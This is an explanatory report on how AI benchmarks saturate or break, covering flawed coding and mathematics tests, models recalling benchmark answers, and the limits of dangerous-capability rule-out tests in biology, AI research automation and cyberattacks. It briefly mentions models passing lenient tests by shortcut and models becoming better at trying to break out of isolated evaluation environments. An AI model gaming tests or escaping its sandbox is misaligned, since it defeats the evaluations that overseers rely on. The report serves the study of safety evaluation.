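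In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't include. One task described a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.

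The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them legitimately, the ceiling would be near 84%, and the best score would be only about 3 points below it, rather than the 19 points implied by a ceiling of 100%. This is a rough estimate because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, and the other 362 may have faults too.

Models can also get past such a ceiling by remembering the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall tasks from the benchmark, all three reproduced parts of the original solutions or descriptions, so their training data probably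 included this material. A further gain of a few points could therefore come from recalling more of the tasks, without any improvement in programming.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

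The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although it could not have exceeded about 70% if models had failed every broken task. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, which must include at least 56 broken tasks by the first count and 105 by the second. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the automated review classified it as the main fault in 4.1%. Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% therefore doesn't always give the ceiling, because some faults raise scores and others lower them.

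Terminal-Bench 2.0 also had lenient tests for at least one task, although its developers had spent an average of three hours checking each task. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor used Claude Opus 4.5 to review the benchmark. In one task, a model had to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version. The tests checked only the contents of the website's files, so a model could have passed by copying the finished files from another folder.

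The blogger wants developers to correct benchmarks as routinely as programmers fix software. A benchmark maintainer objected in the comments that constant changes make results hard to compare over time, especially when companies have withdrawn the older models and nobody can test them again. (Akhtar and colleagues want developers to decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark.)

### FrontierMath before and after correction

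FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reports that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. Additional runs of GPT-5 brought diminishing gains, and Epoch guessed that even unlimited runs of all the available models would solve less than 70% of the problems. It assumed that at most 10% were faulty, which left about 20% that seemed too hard for those models.

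The assumption was far too optimistic. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a new version from June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all problems:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Some of the problems that seemed too hard for the models in 2025 may therefore have had a wrong official answer or a misleading description. Repeated runs can't reveal this, because a correct answer will be marked wrong every time if the official answer is wrong.

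In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading program had rejected right answers to one Tier 4 problem. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that GPT-5 Pro and four settings of GPT-5.2 had already solved the problem. Because the tier has 48 private problems, the correction raised each of their scores by about 2 points, with no change to the models. The larger correction in June also raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts. If that is right, the faults had hidden much of the models' ability but had little effect on which model looked best.

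Scores on Tier 4 rose quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the original private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set, or 40 of 41 private problems. Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The rise from 38% to 97.6% overstates the progress between the two models because part of it comes from the correction.

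### When a high score means mastery

Saturation can mean that models have learned the task. If five models answer every question correctly on a sound test of two-digit addition, there is little reason to write a harder test of the same skill. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and describe saturation as neutral, but they consider it a problem when scores converge because the test is too small or too narrow to show differences that still exist. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most dangerous on benchmarks with known faults, because people may wrongly believe that a question about a model's abilities is settled.

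A good way to start telling these cases apart is to examine the tasks that models still fail. If experts find that these tasks are sound, the models have not mastered the test. If the tasks are faulty, the models may have mastered everything the test can measure, but the passed tasks also need checking, as SWE-Bench Pro showed.

Researchers also have to rule out that models have memorized the answers. FrontierMath allows a direct check because OpenAI doesn't have all the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems available to OpenAI and 55% of those Epoch withheld. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 private problems but only 237 of the solutions. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The Tier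 4 result doesn't suggest that access helped, but it is based on only 28 available problems and 20 withheld ones, all from the uncorrected set.

Even a model that solved all 41 private Tier 4 problems could fail up to about 7% of similar problems, at 95% confidence. That failure rate may not matter for a mathematics assistant, but it could matter when a developer relies on a model to behave safely.

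Mastery of one test is also weak evidence of ability on harder tasks in the same field. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model has a budget of $300 per conjecture to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 (3%).

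## Dangerous-capability tests at their ceiling, 2024–2026

Developers also use benchmarks as rule-out tests, in which they treat a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Whether the score is low enough to be reassuring matters much more than how the model compares with others. Since 2024, leading models have scored too high to provide that reassurance on one test after another.

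### What a score can rule out

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* says the usual justification for releasing a model is that it must be safe if it can't do dangerous things. Suppose making a certain virus requires working out why laboratory experiments fail. An evaluator writes questions about failed experiments and makes them easier than the real work. A model that gets most of them wrong is unlikely to be much help in making the virus.

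A high score on a biology benchmark doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which the questions leave out. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) therefore consider a poor result a good sign but a strong one highly ambiguous.

A small calculation shows what happens at the ceiling. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could help substantially with a dangerous task, and that a model with this ability would pass the test 99% of the time. The value of the result then depends on how many models without the ability also pass:

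| Models without the ability that pass | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 95% | 2.2% | 10.4% |

In the first row, a fail almost rules out danger, and a pass is a reason to worry. In the second row, nearly every model passes, so a pass barely changes the estimate. The evaluator no longer gets the reassurance of a fail and still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, so must rely on the original 10%, which may have been little more than a guess.

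Concluding from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous capability also assumes that the model did its best. Elicitation, the work an evaluator does to draw out a model's full ability, therefore matters most when the score is low. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did better with a real robot than in the test's simulation, and all three laboratory experiments worked. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model had not always checked its programs in the simulator during the test, whereas in the laboratory a person showed it the error messages until the program ran.

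Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time on the hardest of the three tasks in ABC-Bench, which involves getting around the safety checks of companies that sell DNA, so their results are not evidence of whether they could do it. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, without its safety training.

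### Biology tests above the expert baseline

Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight developers in June 2025. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers most often used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), parts of the LAB-Bench collection, and parts of the WMDP benchmark on hazardous knowledge. The last two were already largely saturated.

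LAB-Bench appeared in July 2024. By September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about faulty laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access. The test's designers made these questions by inserting errors into published instructions. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct version, so it is unclear what a high score measures.

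VCT is harder and closer to practical work. Its 322 questions cover laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find online, and expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists on the text-only questions. In April 2026, the biosecurity organization SecureBio (2026) tested an unreleased version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test and beat every expert who had taken it.

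A test can lose its value for ruling out a capability long before it loses its value for comparing models. VCT is not saturated by the definition used for ordinary benchmarks, since about half the points are still available, but it no longer works as a rule-out test. Anthropic had set its threshold at the expert average of 22.1%, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives scores of 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 47.7% for Opus 4.5 and 48.3% for Opus 4.6.

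The same has happened on other biology tests:

| Test | Human experts | A leading model |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | 52.0% (GPT-5.5, unreleased version) |
| SecureBio's creative biology questions | 14% | 60.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ABC-Bench, designing DNA fragments | 33% | 100% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ABC-Bench, programming a laboratory robot | 20% | 100% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

Some of these comparisons are rough. The 14% comes from biologists who answered only some of the creative biology questions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the fragment tasks, and its perfect score covers only the rest. The ABC-Bench experts had at most five hours per task and could not use AI.

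A threshold can also be too high to cross. In one of Anthropic's trials for Claude Opus 4, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model's help. Ho and Berg note that the threshold was five times the average score of people who had only the internet, which was 25%. Anthropic had not published the maximum score, but if it was 100%, nobody could have reached the required 125%.

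Skeptics of AI-assisted bioweapons argue that written tests don't measure the main obstacles, such as manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg accept that the tests largely omit these, but doubt that manual skill is as decisive as some skeptics think. They conclude that the tests aren't strong evidence that amateurs could make a bioweapon with a model's help, but don't rule it out.

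### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards, which are grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels such as ASL-3. A model crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing risk would no longer keep up.

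Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, saturated most of the automated tests for this capability threshold. In one test, which measured how much faster it could make a piece of code run, it achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental harness. The test's threshold was a 300-fold speedup, which Anthropic considers equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. With the standard harness, the model's speedup was less than half as large, which is below the test's threshold.

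Anthropic decided that the automated tests could no longer rule out the capability and relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees. Anthropic asked them whether improvements to the model's harness and tools could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two believed the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reports that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card gives the final result as none of 16. Anthropic still called this rule-out weaker than for any previous model, and thought it highly probable that models could cross the threshold in the near future.

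*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examines the survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would therefore have given the same answers as 16 people who put it at zero. METR recommends adding a lower option, such as less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

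METR also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question again, so the accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have biased the result in one direction, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that it was about ruling ASL-4 in or out, and the table with the main question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

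METR also objected to the threshold itself. AI progress could still accelerate enormously if models ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analyzed all the results while people chose the research direction. Survey respondents would be right to answer "no", because the model would not have fully automated a researcher's job, but their answers would not reveal the danger.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of such automation. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

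Ruling out dangerous capability in biological weapons also depended on a trial with people rather than on a benchmark. Experts with doctorates wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. Fewer errors mean a more dangerous model. The group using Claude Opus 4 averaged 8.4 errors and had two days, the Opus 4.5 group averaged 5.6 and had four days, and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 and had three days. The differences may partly reflect the time available.

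Anthropic had treated fewer than 4.5 errors as an important warning, but it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. It argues that the lower figure better represents the obstacles people meet when they carry out such instructions in a laboratory. Opus 4.6 was on the safe side of both thresholds. The change gives later models more room, since Opus 4.5 had come within 1.1 errors of the old threshold.

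### Time horizons and cyber tests

Saturation is easier to see in METR's time-horizon tests. METR measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on over 80% of the tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval extending to 60 hours.

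The interval is wide because the model fails few of the tasks, and the estimate of where its success rate falls to 50% depends on those few. An argument that the model lacks a capability depends on the upper end of the interval. Here that is 60 hours, longer than a normal working week, so the result could not rule out that the model completes week-long software tasks half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

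Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had also saturated all of the company's cyber tests. The model solved about 100% of Cybench tasks with 30 attempts at each, but only 66% of CyberGym tasks with one attempt at each, so "saturated" fits Cybench better. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber risks, which meant a high score didn't trigger a particular safeguard. The company said it was prioritizing harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse.

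The Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in July 2026 that benchmark saturation was widespread. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and help from human experts. By late 2025 the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Anthropic's experience with Cybench also suggests saturation.

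Slater said the tests covered only basic skills and were far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real computer network, and he did not conclude that the models could do serious damage in practice. In newer tests, including one the testing company Irregular released in June 2026, models must carry out parts of an attack, such as gaining higher access rights or reaching a restricted network. Testing on realistic systems is also risky because models have become better at trying to break out of the isolated environments evaluators use.

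### Which questions still separate models

An average score treats all questions alike, even though some may have stopped providing information years ago. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each question's properties and each test-taker's ability together. In the common version that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

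P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination a determines how sharply the chance rises around that point. The table compares two models, with abilities 1 and 2, on three invented questions:

| Question | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 1.5 | 98.9% | 99.8% |
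| Hard, separates well | 1.5 | 1.5 | 32.1% | 67.9% |
| Hard, separates badly | 1.5 | 0.2 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The third question might be ambiguous, so that even a good model often gets it wrong. The usual measure of how much a question reveals about ability is a²P(1 − P). For a model with ability 1.5, this is 0.012 for the first question, 0.56 for the second and 0.01 for the third. An evaluator would need about 48 questions like the first to learn as much about this model as from one like the second.

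*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that the share of models that fail a question is an inadequate measure of its difficulty, because it also depends on how able those models are. If half of one group of models fails one question and half of a much stronger group fails another, the second question is harder. Item response theory accounts for the models' ability, which also makes it possible to compare models that answered different questions.

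The method can't put an upper limit on a model's ability once the model has answered every question correctly. A higher ability θ always makes a perfect record more likely under the formula, so the best-fitting estimate is infinite. An evaluator can get a finite estimate by assuming beforehand that extreme abilities are unlikely, but the upper limit then comes from that assumption rather than from the test.

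Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied item response theory to biology benchmarks in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (August 2026), a report for the research organization RAND. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, but that a set of difficult ones still distinguished between models. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risks.

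A total score can understate progress when every recent model solves most of the tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and every recent model solves the same 80. If one model solves 4 of the other 20 and its successor solves 12, the total rises from 84% to 92%, which looks like modest progress. But on the 20 tasks that still distinguish the models, the success rate has tripled. Evaluators could report those tasks separately with almost no extra work, though this wouldn't show whether the tasks correspond to actual steps in making a weapon.

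Estimates for individual questions are also uncertain, because AI benchmarks have many questions but relatively few models, whereas educational tests often have thousands of test-takers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers more than 5,000 questions and 192 models, and reports that 1–3% of the questions are enough to predict a model's performance on the full set. But picking the questions with the highest estimated discrimination partly selects estimates that are high by chance, just as picking the best run partly selects for luck. The researchers therefore checked how much of that discrimination remained when they fitted the statistical model a second time.

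Another approach compares how models solve easy questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used questions that the three best models from one half-year had all solved. The researchers had an AI judge compare pairs of correct solutions, including the models' reasoning and tool use, and used the results to predict how well newer models would do on harder questions. The squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as good as the average earlier one.

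The method is least reliable when safety evaluators need it most. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics and science, the method did no better than the simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. Removing the models' reasoning also made the errors three to four times as large in science, coding and cybersecurity, and outside evaluators often can't see the full reasoning of commercial models.

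### How newer system cards decide

Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models. If a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the company has to explain how the model changes the previous report.

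A developer can make a shorter safety argument for a model that is no more capable than one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 28, 2026) concludes that the model does not exceed the capabilities of the company's most capable model. With this comparison, the developer does not have to decide what score would be dangerous, but any mistake in the assessment of the stronger model carries over to the newer one. The comparison also requires tests that the stronger model still fails.

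According to the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version of the model could run an influence campaign. It scored in the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared saturated and took place in a simulation, so the score doesn't show whether the model could manipulate real people on that scale.

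### Treating the capability as present

A saturated rule-out test can still serve as a warning. When a model passes, the developer can assume it has the dangerous capability and add safeguards without waiting for proof. Anthropic did this in 2025, activating ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Ho and Berg consider the decision largely justified, although they think the tests provided no strong evidence of danger. OpenAI took a similar precaution in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached the High level for cyber risks, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

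A test threshold of this kind works best if the developer has decided beforehand what to do when a model exceeds it. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the autonomy thresholds for short tasks, but Anthropic did not conclude that it had the capability and turned to the survey instead. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but wrote that "the system for that has broken down". He thought the formal tests were no longer very informative and that other developers' systems were even worse.

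For a model above the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security and a written case on how the company was reducing the risk from a model with harmful goals of its own. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, and Anthropic published a report making that case even though it had decided that the model was below the threshold. A wrong "no" in the survey would therefore have affected the safeguards less than it might seem.

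For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, the policy's next threshold called for security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the model, which would be more expensive. A more expensive precaution gives a developer a stronger incentive to find that its model doesn't need it, so outsiders should rely less on a judgment they can't check. Ho and Berg note that developers also have reasons to do too little biology testing or to report less than they found, and that published descriptions of these tests often omit details that would not help an attacker.

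### Harder tests, human trials and outside reviewers

New tests can be fairly cheap if the tasks are short. Human experts spent 175 hours on ABC-Bench's tasks and received $200 per completed task, so the 34 results in the final comparison cost less than $7,000, not counting benchmark design. But models already had perfect scores on two of the three tasks when Liu and colleagues published the benchmark. Longer tasks should take models longer to saturate, but they should also cost far more. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

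Uplift trials compare people who use a model with people who don't, which measures the model's effect more directly than a benchmark does. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studies people without expertise because good benchmark results leave it unclear how much a model helps them. Participants do the tasks on a computer, so the study doesn't test laboratory skills.

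Anthropic's creative biology trial for Opus 4.6 had 20 participants with doctorates, who each worked for up to 20 hours over three days. Those with access to the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Such a trial is quick enough to run before a release but too small to detect anything except large differences. By the formula Verma used for training runs, a trial with ten people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.25 standard deviations. Anthropic found no significant difference between the groups using Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but this is only weak evidence that the models were equally helpful.

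Laboratory trials would address the skeptics' objections more directly. Ho and Berg suggest running them regularly, perhaps every six months, since a trial for every release may be too expensive. They caution that a trial could overstate the danger if it supplies equipment an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it if participants have less time and motivation than an attacker would.

Outside reviewers have less reason than a developer to want a particular result, but they depend on the developer for access. SecureBio had access to the unreleased GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model. OpenAI had turned off its biological content filter, but the model still refused so many of the tasks in one test that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from that test. Axios reported that US agencies had until August 1,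 2026, to set up a classified process for testing leading models. Keeping the tasks secret makes them harder for developers to train on, but it also prevents the public from checking the results.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 evidence took longer, running from March 6, a month after the release, to April 27, when METR delivered its findings to Anthropic. By then, Anthropic had published its *System Card* (2026) for the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but didn't, and it made no redactions. When METR finished, it could draw on nearly three months of public use, evidence that a reviewer advising on a release would not have.

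## How many attempts a safety test allows, and which it counts, 2024–2026

A model can also pass a rule-out test because the evaluator gave it too few attempts or stopped each attempt too early. For many dangers, evaluators need to know the best of many runs, even though reporting only that run makes an optimization method look better than it usually is. If a model refuses to help with a weapon 99 times and complies the hundredth time, the person asking has what they wanted, so the average failure rate of 1% understates the harm.

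### At least one success, or success every time

If an evaluator knows a model's success rate, the formula for repeated runs gives pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In practice, evaluators have to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had OpenAI's Codex write n = 200 programs for each of 164 programming problems. If c of the programs for a problem passed its tests, their estimate for that problem is

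pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that k randomly chosen attempts all failed. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

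Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. Putting the measured success rate of 30% into the simpler formula gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83.2%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It gives too low a figure on average, as Johnson's bootstrap does, because the same failed attempt can count more than once. In a safety test, the error makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

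Some users need a model to succeed every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, and C(c, k)/C(n, k) estimates it from n attempts with c successes. Researchers call this measure pass^k, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) traces it to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for models that use tools while dealing with a user. A model with a 90% success rate has almost a 100% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), but only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten (pass^10).

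A safeguard also has to work every time. If it holds in 99% of attempts, the chance that it holds 100 times in a row is 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The chance that a safeguard holds in all k attempts (pass^k for holding) and the chance that it fails at least once (pass@k for failing) always add up to 100%.

Pass@k is the right measure of danger only if an attacker can recognize a successful attempt. A version of Codex with further training wrote at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems in 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues picked one program per problem without running the tests, choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, only 44.5% were correct. An intruder can see whether he has gained access to a computer, but an amateur with a hundred different laboratory protocols may not know which one works, so pass@100 would overstate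 how much the model helps him.

Allowing many attempts can also saturate a test. With the 30 attempts per task that Anthropic allowed on Cybench, a model that solved each task in 15% of its attempts would have scored about 99%.

### A behavior that appears in 2% of runs

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2% of runs. An evaluator who does ten runs will miss it 82% of the time, since 0.98^10 is 0.82. With 100 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 87%. The table also gives the highest rate that an evaluator can't exclude, at 95% confidence, after seeing no case at all:

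| Runs | Chance of seeing a 2% behavior at least once | Highest rate still possible if it never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 87% | 3.0% |
| 150 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 228 | 99% | 1.3% |

A behavior that occurs in a quarter of all runs can still not appear in ten test runs. Even a rate of 1.3% would produce about 130 cases in 10,000 uses.

These figures assume that every run has the same probability of a harmful answer, but some requests are much more likely than others to get one. For example, two models might each give harmful answers 2% of the time, averaged over 100 requests. The first has a 2% chance of giving one on every request, while the second always gives one on two of the requests and never on the rest. With 100 attempts per request, the expected share of requests that get at least one harmful answer is 87% for the first model and 2% for the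 second. Because their averages are the same, an evaluator needs repeated attempts at each request to tell the models apart.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 was next, averaging 16 steps.

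In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

The success rate doubled, but ten attempts are too few to measure it well. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If both had the same true success rate and nine successes between them, a gap of at least three successes in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. An evaluator would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true rates of 30% and 60%.

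Other evidence also favors the newer checkpoint. It completed AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier one never did, though three successes against none in ten would not be statistically significant on its own either. Epoch AI writes that the earlier checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the newer one is much better at developing exploits, which are ways to take advantage of a security flaw. Many of the benchmarks people first used for this comparison were nearly saturated, so they could hide the gap.

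For a decision about safeguards, the difference between the checkpoints may matter less than the fact that both completed the attack. The table applies the estimates for pass@k and pass^k to their results:

| Attempts | Earlier version, at least one success | Newer version, at least one success | Earlier version, all succeed | Newer version, all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
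| 3 | 70.8% | 96.7% | 0.8% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 100% | 0% | 2.4% |

The 100% is only an estimate. The newer version failed four of its ten attempts, so any five of the ten include at least one success, but five new attempts could all fail.

An attacker who can try five times would probably succeed with either version. But this assumes that failed attempts cost nothing, and AISI points out that its networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. Suppose that defenders notice each failed attempt with probability d and then shut the attacker out. The chance of eventual success is

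p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If an attacker can keep trying until defenders notice a failure, a 30% success rate per attempt gives a 100% chance of eventually succeeding when defenders never notice, 46% when they notice half of the failures, and 30% when they notice every one. The single-attempt rate is therefore the right measure when defenders notice every failure, and pass@k becomes more relevant as they notice fewer.

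### Token budgets and untuned schedules

A safety test also has to limit how long each attempt can last. Evaluators often do this with a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can read and write during an attempt. A small budget can make a model look less capable than it is.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million. An evaluator who capped each attempt at 10 million would have seen no complete attack, however many attempts each model had. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models up to February 2026, reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens. Performance was still improving at the highest budget.

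AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports on shorter cyber tasks that AISI and the testing company Irregular ran with unusually large token budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the increase is constant, each doubling of the token budget adds about 5.4 percentage points. With a danger threshold of 20%, this model would look safe in any test that allowed fewer than about 14 million tokens. The larger budget was affordable in AISI's tests, where an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The main expense comes from running many tasks several times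 each.

Irregular proposes choosing the budget for each attempt by its cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If attempts succeed 2% of the time at $2 each, 25% at $10 and 40% at $50, the cost per success is $100, $40 and $125 respectively, so the $10 budget is best. Specialists in annealing choose run lengths the same way.

The cheapest budget is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be too small to rule out a capability, because some tasks may be solvable only with a larger budget. A well-funded attacker may accept $125 per success if the alternative is no success.

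### Why AISI keeps a small budget

AISI still uses a limit of only 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time. It estimates time horizons as METR does, but for a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The fixed limit makes results comparable between models. It also keeps the test from saturating, since AISI found that success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time.

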